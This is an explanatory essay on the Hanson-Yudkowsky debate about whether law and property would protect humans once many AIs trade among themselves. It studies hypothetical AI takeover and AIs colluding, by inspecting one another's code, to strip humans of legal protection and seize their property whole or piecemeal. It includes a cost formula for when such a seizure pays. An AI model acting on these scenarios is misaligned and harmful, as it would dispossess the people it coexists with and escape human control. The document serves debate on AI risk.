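# Law, property and trade as safeguards in an economy of many AIs

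## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who works on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. They posted almost daily on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about systematic mistakes in human thinking, and answered each other in the comments. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky is a research fellow, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a transcript of the two men's 2011 spoken debate.

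Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether one AI project could improve so fast that it left everyone else behind. They also argued, mostly in the second week of December, about how people would fare if that did not happen and many AIs worked, owned property and traded with one another. Hanson thought the law would protect people in such a world much as it protects retirees and foreigners today. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would agree among themselves to exclude people from the law's protection.

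In "Setting the Stage" (18 November), Hanson wrote that he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

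### The terms of the debate

An *em*, or brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. If a firm scanned an experienced tax lawyer's brain and ran the model on its servers, the em would give the advice the lawyer would give, and the firm could make a thousand copies of it overnight. Hanson expected ems to arrive before AI that programmers write from scratch. In "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November), he predicted that dozens of groups would try to build one as soon as an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead of its nearest rival. He developed much of his thinking about law with ems in mind, then extended it to other AIs. That extension needs a separate argument, because an em starts with a human's habits and loyalties and another kind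 of AI may not.

*Foom* is the debaters' word for a very fast rise in AI ability driven by AI improving itself. Yudkowsky explained the idea in "Hard Takeoff" (2 December) by comparing two ways of investing in bonds. An investor who never buys more bonds collects the same interest every year, so total earnings grow linearly, y = m·t. An investor who spends the interest on more bonds earns in proportion to the amount already held, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(m·t). Computers were already improving exponentially through the work of human researchers, whose brains stayed the same. If the improving computers took over the research, Yudkowsky argued, progress should either peter out or go much faster than exponentially, and anything in between would be an unlikely coincidence.

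His example was an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that it would need another fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents much more computing power. Every later improvement to its code runs on perhaps ten thousand times as much hardware, so it does more to speed up the next one.

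A *local takeover* happens when one AI or one project grows from weak to stronger than the rest of the world combined, with little outside help. Hanson had opened the exchange on 12 November with a hypothetical example, in a post called "Fund UberTool?". UberTool is a company whose tools are good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main advances private, and it improves its tools until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

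Under *distributed growth*, AI ability rises across many firms and systems that trade and share improvements, and none is far ahead. Suppose one company finds a better way for AIs to read medical scans and sells it to hospitals and software firms. A rival copies most of the method within months, and a third company builds it into a product that the first one buys. Everyone's AI improves, perhaps very quickly, but no company could have made that progress alone.

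*Institutions* are the laws, courts, contracts, markets and enforcement that agents use to keep the peace and make deals. A shopkeeper who sends goods to a stranger in another city relies on the courts to make the stranger pay. Hanson thought that institutions, more than goodwill, explain how people cooperate on the scale of nations and world markets.

### Two pictures of rapid growth

In Yudkowsky's usual story of a local takeover, researchers only partly understand the AI they are building. It becomes able to improve itself, changes itself haphazardly for a while, and ends up far more capable than its makers, with goals that nobody chose. Hanson summarised the timing as "a few weeks", with no period when others could notice the AI while it was still weak enough to destroy. Yudkowsky objected that a week is a long time for a computer, because a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15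 sequential operations in that time. In "What I Think, If Not Why" (11 December), he added that his argument did not depend on the rise taking a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if others discovered the AI after the first year, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky thought a project could plausibly stay secret for that long.

Hanson also expected fast growth. He guessed that an economy run by ems or AIs might double every week to every month, while the present one takes about sixteen years. But he doubted that the growth would happen inside one project. In "Wrapping Up" (7 December) he described a large community of AI developers with real customers, most of them following common standards and sharing what their systems had learned. He wrote that the whole sector might grow very quickly, but that it would still be hard to imagine one project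 zooming far ahead of the others. Eleven years later, in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again distinguished the speed of the change from its concentration in one project. The scenario he had doubted in 2008 was one in which the change came both very fast and in one place, and he still gave it a probability above zero.

Yudkowsky tried to summarize Hanson's view fairly in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (3 December), but warned that he might be attacking a straw man. As he understood it, there would be many different AIs, each at or above human level in its own specialty but none better than a person at everything. The AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and they and their owners would go through a collective foom. Existing people and companies would benefit too, though their share of the economy might shrink.

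Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over which of these futures to hope for. In "Total Tech Wars" (29 November), Hanson argued that people can treat any big new technology as a fight to the finish, and that this belief helps bring such a fight about. He wrote that most conflicts in modern societies take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners seldom hurt losers much by spending their gains. He wanted the firms that built ems to seek ordinary profits and let themselves become dependent on one another.

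Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depended mainly on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead, even when developers keep their discoveries to themselves. If it is somewhat steep, a developer who hoards discoveries can come to dominate, and sharing prevents this. If it contains cliffs, some developer will eventually make a discovery that lets it take over the world, even if everyone had shared honestly until then. He thought AI progress would be of this last kind. The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", he went further and called a future without any single highest authority the "obviously abhorrent" one, because agents able to attack each other would put their resources into defence and into racing to seize whatever nobody owned.

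The two pictures rest on different views of how much one system can gain from its own insights and how much it needs from others. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, the underlying design of a mind, so an AI that understood its own design could find large improvements alone. He also thought AIs of different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned, so each one's gains would not spread to the others. Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, a large stock of small, separately useful pieces of knowledge that no single project could assemble. He expected AI systems to settle on common standards, as most technologies have, which would make sharing easy. He estimated that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

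### The two claims

The rest of the dispute starts from Hanson's picture. Two claims carry it.

Hanson claimed that in a distributed economy, law and property would protect people even if the AIs did not care about them, because the AIs would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves. He assumed the AIs would be law-abiding enough to respect property. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" (9 December), he expected future societies to enforce limited property rights, for instance in land or sunlight. These would give even people who produced nothing a tiny share of a vast income, "plenty for survival". He did not predict that people would keep their jobs or their say in how the world runs.

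*Only a local takeover makes an AI's values decisive.* An AI that has outgrown everyone needs nothing from others, so, as Hanson said, only its values could lead it to treat them as much more than raw materials. Yudkowsky illustrated the choice with an AI that gets 10 units of whatever it wants if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes everything. An AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people would choose the 1,000. Hanson accepted the danger in that case, but he thought that where no AI can take everything, each has to trade for what it wants, and people need not worry much about what that is.

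Yudkowsky rejected both claims with the same objection. Even if no AI pulled ahead of the other AIs, he wrote under "Wrapping Up", the AIs as a group could pull ahead of people. For the AIs, agreeing to exclude slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from the system would then be a "trivial coordination problem". If he was right, the AIs' values determine what happens to people whether or not one AI pulls ahead of the others, and keeping power spread out provides much less safety than Hanson supposed.

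The AIs' values could still matter a great deal even if Hanson was right that law would keep people safe. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to a 2009 post by Hanson, distinguishes two senses of sharing a value. Two people who each care about their own pleasure share a value in a thin sense, and neither has much reason to mind if the other would rather play croquet. An AI that wanted people to enjoy themselves would share their values in a stronger sense, and living alongside it would in principle be far better than trading with an AI that wanted something else. Calling the AIs' values "decisive" can therefore mean that they determine whether people survive and keep their property, or that they determine how good the resulting world is. Hanson's argument about institutions mainly concerns survival and property.

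### The posts that carry the dispute

All but the last of these posts are in the book.

- **5 December 2008, "Friendly Projects vs. Products" (Hanson).** Hanson asks which danger "friendly AI" is meant to address: that the winners of a race to build AI will mistreat the losers, or that the AIs will turn on their makers. Yudkowsky answers at once that he means the AIs.
- **6 December 2008, "Shared AI Wins" (Hanson).** New technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then converge. Hanson expects the same of AI, with improvements spreading as a result.
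- **7 December 2008, "Wrapping Up" (Hanson).** Hanson sets out both pictures and his case for institutions. Yudkowsky's objection about writing people out of the system is in the comments, with Hanson's first reply.
- **8 December 2008, "True Sources of Disagreement" (Yudkowsky).** Yudkowsky restates Hanson's view as trust in a "legacy legal system" that AIs dare not break for fear of losing their own protection, and says that he expects a rather different outcome.
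- **9 December 2008, "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" (Hanson).** Hanson argues that even wholly selfish agents can sustain a world economy. Yudkowsky replies that AIs able to inspect each other's code would find it all the easier to cut people out.
- **9 December 2008, "Two Visions Of Heritage" (Hanson).** The post contains the prediction about limited property rights. Yudkowsky asks what good the future would hold if almost nobody in it valued what people value now.
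- **11 December 2008, "What I Think, If Not Why" (Yudkowsky).** Yudkowsky lists his positions without arguing for them, among them that a self-improving AI's values will eventually freeze for good.
- **October 2009, "Prefer Law to Values" (Hanson).** Hanson compares living among far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree looks for low prices and safety from theft, and cares much less about how the locals answer surveys about their values.

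## Why would AIs keep laws that also protect people?

Hanson's argument about AIs begins with how people already cooperate. In *Wrapping Up*, he wrote that humans evolved to bond in pairs and small groups, and that these bonds are of little use among millions of strangers. He thought people cooperate on that scale because they dislike risk, because their values clash mostly over resources, which fighting destroys, and because they have the intelligence and institutions to make and enforce deals that benefit both sides.

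On Hanson's account, shared values are only one basis for cooperation. He wrote that he raised his own children because they shared his values, but taught other people's children because he was paid to. He thought neighbours should let someone raise pit bulls only if the owner could pay for any harm the dogs did. Similarly, AI developers could control an AI directly, rely on property rights to make its work benefit them, or build one with cooperative values.

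Together with Hanson's replies in the comments, the post gives an argument in four steps:

1. Cooperation among large numbers of strangers depends on institutions much more than on inborn bonds.
2. AIs that live and trade in large numbers will therefore need institutions to keep the peace among themselves.
3. People will hold property and make contracts under the same institutions, so an attack on people would threaten those institutions.
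4. AIs that want to keep the institutions will leave people alone, even if they care nothing about them.

Hanson's conclusion depends on the claim that an attack on people would threaten the AIs' own institutions, but this is the part he explained least. He wrote only that it is "far from easy" to coordinate to exterminate humans while preserving such institutions. His reasoning was presumably that an AI that saw a court give a person's land to someone stronger would wonder whether its own property was safe.

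### Ems and copying

Hanson first made the argument about ems. Each copy of an em needs a machine to run on, and perhaps a robot body, that somebody owns. Hanson expected people to authorise copies on borrowed or rented hardware only if they thought the copies would have lives worth living.

The tax lawyer's em, for example, agrees to be copied if the copy will earn enough to pay its rent and live in a way the em would accept for itself. The hardware's owner agrees because renting out the machine is better than leaving it idle. But if the owner could keep the copy's earnings, or double the rent once the copy was running, the em would refuse and the owner would lose the business. When property rights are enforced, both sides can expect to gain, so more copies are made. A population that grows through such contracts therefore has an unusually strong interest in contract law.

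Hanson concluded that ems would not exterminate humans "mainly" because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems. The word "mainly" allows that an em's human loyalties might also restrain it. If an AI had no such loyalties, humans' safety would depend entirely on those institutions.

### Robots as immigrants

In October 2009 Hanson applied the same reasoning to AIs of every kind, which he called robots. He had asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of robots they would want, and most chose weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, about two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought the experts were still missing the larger point.

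Hanson compared choosing robots to a country choosing immigrants. Admitting only weak or stupid people, so that the natives could feel superior, would make the whole country worse off. A sensible country wants immigrants capable enough to be good trading partners and law-abiding enough to keep the peace. Their other values matter less. A hiker might prefer immigrants who dislike hiking, because they won't crowd the trails, and might welcome those with similar tastes in food, because local shops will then stock more of what the hiker likes. Hanson made two larger exceptions, because immigrants who can vote might overturn the law under which the natives prosper, and very unhappy ones might revolt.

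As long as robots were not vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be as capable as possible, provided that they were peaceful and both sides accepted the law as a good enough way to settle disputes. If robots got what they wanted mainly through trade, people would not need to care much what that was. Once robots were vastly more capable, people would be like retirees choosing a country to live in.

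The 2008 argument in "Wrapping Up" was meant to show that AIs would respect the law because they need it. This comparison assumes that respect, since a country choosing immigrants can look for people who are already law-abiding and turn the others away. One reader commented under the 2009 post that builders who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence. On that reading, Hanson was partly recommending which value to build in first. In his favour, obedience to the law is still a much narrower requirement than agreement with everything people care about.

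### The three fears of foreigners

Hanson returned to the comparison in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (April 2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that a powerful AI could be a disaster for humans without wanting to destroy them. He said that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson called this concern an unhealthy obsession with the values of foreigners. He thought Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the ordinary reasons for fearing foreigners, and he listed three of those.

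Our distant ancestors feared strangers. Their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew, and killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably the safest course. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since allowed people to live with others who look, talk and act differently. For these to work, the others must know what behaviour to expect and speak a language that someone can translate, but they do not otherwise need to share anyone's values.

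People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, a problem that gets worse when the newcomers want the same things.

War and theft worried Hanson more. Both have become much rarer over the last few centuries, but he accepted that nobody can guarantee the trend will continue. He argued that the methods that reduced them rely little on sympathy for distant people and far more on the ability to make binding commitments and monitor what others do, so he thought people should work on improving those abilities.

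Many readers took Hanson to be saying that robots were harmless. He added a note denying this and saying that robots' values made some difference. But he thought that worrying about how far those values differed from ours distracted people from two better priorities. The first was to have people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances would include both. The second was to use the same institutions, or at least similar ones, to keep the peace among people, among robots and between the two, with as few formal distinctions as possible.

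This advice helps explain why an attack on people might threaten the AIs' institutions. Suppose people and AIs record their land in one registry, sue in the same courts and own shares in the same companies. A ruling that cancelled every human owner's title would hurt the AIs that rent from those owners, lend to them or own land jointly with them. If human titles sat in a separate registry under a separate statute, AIs could close that registry without much harm to themselves. The protection Hanson described therefore depends partly on how people arrange the institutions while they still can.

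Chalmers replied that AIs would be enormously more powerful than people. People might have too little to offer them in payment, and AIs might have little incentive to respect the existing human legal system. Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, answered that such a gap makes sense if a single machine emerges from a basement and takes over the world, but much less sense if the whole of civilisation speeds up. Each generation would then live alongside others of roughly comparable power, as generations always have. Hanson also doubted that having more generations alive at once would make their conflicts unmanageable. The argument about comparable power is a good answer for AIs dealing with slightly older AIs, but it is less reassuring for people who stay as they are while many generations of AI come and go, because AIs would still become far more powerful than them.

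### Can selfish agents sustain an economy?

Yudkowsky disputed the first step, that large-scale cooperation rests more on institutions than on inborn feeling. He argued in the comments under "Wrapping Up" that people have an evolved sense of honour and group morality, which makes them keep agreements with trading partners even when cheating would pay. If people were genuinely selfish, he wrote, the economy would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing. He gave the example of Zimbabwe and other failed states, where police routinely stop buses and collect bribes from the passengers. Police without even that much restraint would shoot the passengers and take everything, unless they expected to collect more bribes from them later.

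Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. He argued that genuinely selfish humans would have to spend more on local coordination, where evolved habits help, but that larger-scale coordination would be just as easy. He also asked why anyone should assume that an AI would be genuinely selfish merely because its designers had not explicitly made it friendly.

Hanson returned to this point two days later in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* Economists often hear that their models leave out too much of human nature, so he found it odd to hear that they assumed too much of it. Unless they need more realism, economists assume agents who are selfish, live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and perfectly enforce every deal. To a first approximation, Hanson wrote, economists cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. He said they understood "just fine" how selfish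 creatures could cooperate, and that a selfish population might spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive.

AIs would also have ways to win trust that humans lack. They might let others inspect parts of their minds, to show that they believed what they said or would do what they promised. But Hanson cautioned that an AI might sincerely report beliefs it had formed by deceiving itself. Other agents might therefore want an audit trail showing where the beliefs came from.

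The trouble with Hanson's appeal to standard economics is that it assumes agents perfectly enforce every deal. With that assumption, an economist can show that selfish agents will trade, but not that selfish police and judges will do their jobs. Yudkowsky's bus example is about those police and judges. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) reviewed the research on law in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* and found that standard microeconomics, and most of the work applying economics to law, takes government enforcement of property and contracts for granted. A reader of Hanson's post raised a related doubt, that Hanson had moved from humans to self-modifying AIs but kept the humans' system of property rights. The reader wanted "extremely strong arguments" before relying on that.

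Yudkowsky then narrowed his objection to selfish beings with limited attention, who cannot watch everyone who might betray them. He thought an AI that could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would have far less trouble. So he and Hanson both expected AIs to be able to run an economy, and evolved honour matters less to their dispute than it first seems to. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would cooperate so well that they could easily leave people out.

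### Law as an equilibrium

Some economists and political scientists have tried to explain why laws are enforced, rather than assuming that they are. They treat law as an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning while everyone else keeps to it. In *Why are some laws ineffective and how do we make them work*, an extract from his book *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu asks why a law, which is only ink on paper, changes what people do. A new speed limit makes drivers slow down and sends the traffic warden after the few who do not. Fear of a fine may explain why drivers obey, but the warden's behaviour also needs explaining. According to Hadfield and Weingast's summary of his earlier work, Basu proposed that law gives officials a shared point on which to coordinate. As long as officials punish what the law forbids, everyone else has a reason to obey it.

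*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) applies similar reasoning to governments. It models the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who have to act together when officials overstep. Limits on a government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

Hadfield and Weingast modeled the problem with two buyers and a seller who trade repeatedly. In each period the seller has a chance to cheat. A buyer can punish cheating only by refusing to trade in the next period, and one buyer's refusal does not hurt the seller enough to prevent it. For example, suppose cheating gains the seller 15 and each lost contract costs the seller 10. The seller comes out 5 ahead if only the cheated buyer refuses to trade, but 5 behind if both buyers refuse.

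Getting both buyers to boycott is hard because they lose something by it too, and because reasonable buyers can disagree about what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast therefore added a public body that classifies each action as a breach of contract or not. Both buyers boycott after a breach, even when only one was the victim. A buyer will go along with this only if the body's rulings protect what that buyer cares about often enough to make up for what they lose by boycotting.

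Expectations matter as much as the rules. If the seller thinks each buyer is 90% likely to join a boycott, the expected loss from cheating is 18, which is still more than the gain. At 70%, it falls to 14, and cheating becomes profitable again. Hadfield and Weingast argued that the rules must therefore be public, clear, stable and general, and that the body's reasoning must be open and impartial. They derived these features from what buyers need to coordinate, without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

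The model supports Hanson on the first step. Its agents can sustain a legal order without a government that has a monopoly on force and without an inborn respect for rules. The model assumes that they can all see what the seller does and that they expect to keep dealing with one another. AIs that could inspect one another closely would fit the first assumption better than humans do. Hadfield and Weingast also point to legal orders that worked without a central enforcer, including those of ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, the merchants of medieval Europe and gold-rush California before it had a state government. These cases are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, since everyone in them was human and presumably had the sense of honour he was talking about.

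A society can also need institutions and fail to build them. Hadfield and Weingast describe two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries and in countries moving to a market economy. Reformers introduced the courts and legal codes of stable countries, and in many places these became hopelessly corrupt. Hadfield and Weingast did not claim to know how to create legal order where it was missing. This gives Hanson's argument some support, because his AIs would inherit working courts and markets. Agents who know how hard these are to rebuild have a good reason not to put them at risk.

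### Whom a stable legal order includes

The theory gives less support to the claim that the AIs' legal order would protect people, because the same agents can often settle into any of several equilibria. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson examines a game between rival claimants and explains political institutions as a way of selecting one equilibrium among many.

Suppose two farmers want the same field. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 5. If one claims it and the other gives way, the claimant gains 10 and the other gets nothing. "The northern farmer always gets the field" is an equilibrium, because the southern farmer would only lose by fighting. The opposite rule is also an equilibrium. A court or a custom can settle which rule applies, and Myerson argues that ideas of justice can do so even among selfish agents. But the payoffs do not rule out a stable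 arrangement in which southern farmers never own anything.

Hadfield and Weingast's model is less encouraging than it first seems. In the model, neither buyer can protect the rules alone, so the rules have to serve both. Hadfield and Weingast call this feature universality and argue that it requires getting rid of systems of privilege, but in a footnote they limit it to the agents whose help is essential to enforcement.

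Adding a third buyer to the illustration shows how much that limit matters. A boycott by the first two still costs the seller 20, which is enough to protect them both. If the public body does not count cheating the third buyer as a breach, the first two are as safe as before and keep trading, the third walks away alone, and the seller comes out 5 ahead every time. If cheating gained the seller 25 instead, only a boycott by all three would prevent it, so the rules would have to protect the third buyer as well.

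As long as AIs need human judges, customers, voters or investors to make the law work, the law has to offer people something. But if AIs came to do nearly all the enforcing and trading, a boycott by people would do an offender very little harm. Hanson's argument would then rest on the AIs' fear of what might follow if they changed the rules. The model gives some basis for that fear, because each buyer accepts the losses from a boycott only if it expects the rules to last. Taking rights away from existing owners might weaken that expectation in a way that never having granted those rights would not.

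Past legal systems have often drawn such lines. The economists Wallis and North point out that modern societies apply impersonal rules equally to all citizens, but that not everyone is a citizen with full rights. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists what economists think a constitution needs to enforce itself. It must set clear public limits on the ruler and reflect a bargain that benefits both the ruler and the citizens who make it. It must also advance the interests of the citizenry's "politically important groups", which may leave out many people.

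The United States offers evidence for both sides. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy would have been self-enforcing by about 1800 but for slavery, which repeatedly brought the country to crisis. The Civil War ended slavery as a source of political division, and self-enforcing democracy returned after the Compromise of 1877, though they note that this was only for white males. A legal order could become stable, then, while leaving out most of the population. But the earlier crises show that excluding people can endanger an order when the insiders disagree about the exclusion. Mixing people and AIs together, as Hanson advises, would make such disagreement more likely, because some AIs would have their own reasons to take people's side.

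## Could AIs cut people out of the law and keep it for themselves?

Yudkowsky expected AIs to build a stable legal order that left people out. In his comments under "Wrapping Up", he said Hanson's case had a gap, since it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with one another than that people will keep pace with AIs. Common standards and a market in improvements might do this for AIs, but they would do little for a human brain, whose neurons, by his figures, run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.

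Yudkowsky described the people in an economy of many AIs as "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing", and each of these traits removes a reason for AIs to keep them in the legal system. People that slow could not notice a plot and respond in time. Defenceless people could not inflict serious losses on an attacker. If they also contributed nothing, no AI would lose a worker or a supplier by getting rid of them, and the AIs could share out their property. Yudkowsky was talking about AIs with no innate drive to value sentient life, but in 2008 he did not know how to build in such a drive.

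He called the agreement trivial to reach because every AI would gain from it. Ten AIs that wanted to rob somebody would quarrel if they had to pick the victims from among themselves, and each would worry that the others were plotting against it. If they robbed humans instead, none of the ten would have to lose.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a longer version of the argument. In it, two AIs agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first strike a bargain. The agreement doesn't require them to treat most of the Earth as human property. One AI might worry that robbing people would make it look like a thief to the other, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely, just as a man who takes eggs from his hen doesn't look like a thief to his neighbours.

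Unlike the hen, which never owned the barn, people in Hanson's economy start out owning nearly everything. In a closer example on the page, the founders of a city give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the arrangement would not last, but they do not claim to know how or when the city's human residents would take control.

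In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi defends a position close to Hanson's and rejects the comparison with animals. He draws on Katja Grace's point that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if someone could explain the job and the pay. AIs will be able to talk to people. Assadi also mentions a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is far less sophisticated than Amazon but is in no danger of Amazon taking his stock. The example shows that property can be secure despite a large gap in ability. But Amazon would have to answer to courts and police that it does not run, an obstacle that AIs would not face if they staffed the courts and police themselves.

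In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pressed his guest, Assadi, about animals. Filan said that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them without worrying that AIs might one day follow the example. Assadi answered that animals themselves follow no rule against killing. He added that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

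### Inspection in place of institutions

People need law partly because of their own limits. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, lists some of them: people can remember and process only so much, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

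Yudkowsky thought that AIs able to inspect one another's code would have "no trouble coordinating" to cut people out. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's computing power and are thinking of dividing up all human land, but each fears that the other will attack it afterwards. Two human rulers would need a treaty and some way to enforce it, but the AIs could let each other inspect their minds for plans to attack. If their minds were too tangled to read, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could redesign themselves to be readable, or jointly oversee the building of another AI that both trusted to act for them. People could not take part in such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

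Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how ems might do this. A group saves an em's state, makes copies from it, and tests their loyalties in staged situations and by watching their software run. Each copy works for a short time, then agrees to be deleted before experience can change its values, and a fresh copy of the saved em takes over. Shulman thought any number of such copies could act together without a law to govern them.

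Two rival groups could then police a treaty with joint teams of copies from both, working inside a program that each side could inspect. The teams would send only short, public messages, and the groups would regularly reset the copies to their saved states so they could not take secrets back to their own side. Shulman thought such methods might eventually join many groups into a single world authority.

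Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that species and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones, which suggests that sharing values requires substantial sacrifices. It may be impossible to merge copies back into one mind once they have adapted to different jobs, so a group that keeps resetting its members gives up much of what they learn. Property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains with fewer sacrifices. Ems would need property rights against other groups' ems anyway, and applying the same system among their own copies would take little extra effort. By the same reasoning, AIs with a working land registry could easily leave the human entries in it, though they would still gain from taking the land.

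Assadi doubts that AIs can see into each other as well as Yudkowsky supposes. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that perfectly rational parties can still fail to agree when they hide what they know or cannot bind their future selves. If two AIs jointly built a third to enforce a treaty, one might hide a back door that a less capable partner might be unable to find.

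Even imperfect inspection could weaken Hanson's argument. AIs might still need courts for ordinary disputes but be able to assure one another that an AI willing to rob humans would not rob other AIs. But they could inspect only minds that already existed. An AI built ten years later might think differently about robbing other AIs, and earlier AIs could rule this out only by keeping control over how later ones were built.

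### Hanson's answer and its gap

Hanson's only direct reply was that exterminating people while preserving the AIs' own institutions would be far from easy, but he did not explain why.

Hanson's own forecast, that people would keep only limited rights such as rights to land, made the answer harder to defend. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he wrote that nobody would enforce a system that gave most future income to "ancients", people who live on from earlier times, just as nobody today would let a few firms own every word and charge for its use. Yudkowsky asked him to explain, step by step, what a poor majority of AIs would think as they came to reject the old legal system, and how they would replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies.

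It was a good question, because Hanson had accepted that future agents could drop very large human claims and keep the rest of the law. Agents that can agree to do this have already solved part of the problem he called hard. He could have answered that very large claims differ from modest ones. Nearly every AI would want to end a rule that let a few owners collect most of the world's income, but a rule protecting modest holdings of land would also protect the AIs' own holdings. That answer works only if AIs think the same rule covers human land and AI land.

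Assadi explains better than Hanson did why it would be difficult for AIs to cut people out. He treats secure property as a *focal point*, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect others to. To abandon it, AIs would need another arrangement that they could all identify. Assadi considers an obvious candidate, "property for AIs only", but replies that people can divide the world along countless natural lines and that most of those divisions never lead to war. He also sees no reason why the sides should be AIs and humans when coalitions could include both.

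### What a seizure would cost the AIs

A simple calculation makes the disagreement more precise. The formula and numbers are the author's illustration, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used them. Suppose the AIs are deciding as a group whether to seize everything people own.

- **H** is the value of the human assets.
- **V** is what the AIs gain each year from being able to trust that property is secure.
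- **p** is the chance that the seizure damages that trust among the AIs themselves.
- **d** is the share of V that they would then lose each year.
- **r** is the discount rate, which measures how much less a gain next year is worth than the same gain today.

A yearly loss of d × V that never ends is worth d × V / r today. The AIs suffer it with probability p, so seizure pays if

H > p × d × V / r

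Suppose V = 100, d = 0.2 and r = 0.05. If seizing human assets damages trust, the AIs lose dV = 20 a year, which is worth 20/0.05 = 400 today. The human assets are worth 50, so the AIs gain from seizure only if p, the probability that it damages trust, is below 50/400 = 0.125. The expected loss is 40 at p = 0.1 and 80 at p = 0.2.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on all the other numbers and still disagree about p. Yudkowsky in effect put it near zero, because an AI would know that it was not human and would not expect to be the next victim. Hanson's argument works only if p is high enough that the AIs would rather leave people alone. Clearly defining the group of victims lowers p. A weak AI would have less reason to worry if AIs seized the property of "humans" than if they seized the property of "owners too weak to resist", a group that might include it.

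Growth could help people. If the AI economy becomes ten times as large while human assets stay at 50, V rises to 1,000, and even a 2% chance of damage gives seizure an expected loss. This fits Hanson's picture of people living on a tiny share of a vast income. The result also depends on how long the damage lasts. With V back at 100, if trust recovers completely after ten years, the present value of the loss is about 154 instead of 400, and seizure pays unless p is above about 32%.

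AIs might also gain more by seizing human property a little at a time. Suppose that seizing a fifth of it, worth 10, carries only a 2% chance of damaging trust. The expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain. Five such seizures would gain 50 with an expected loss of about 40, whereas taking everything at once might carry a 20% risk and an expected loss of 80. Filan raised partial expropriation in the interview, and Assadi agreed that it has sometimes been economically rational.

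Treating the AIs as one group also overlooks the danger that one of them acts alone. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate people, and that once one had done it the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another because an attack on property would threaten them all, but this again assumes that the other AIs see an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

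### What happened to everyone else's property

Nobody can yet measure p for AIs, but people have often expropriated one another, that is, taken property without the owner's consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. To judge p from these cases, we need to know what happened to owners outside the targeted group.

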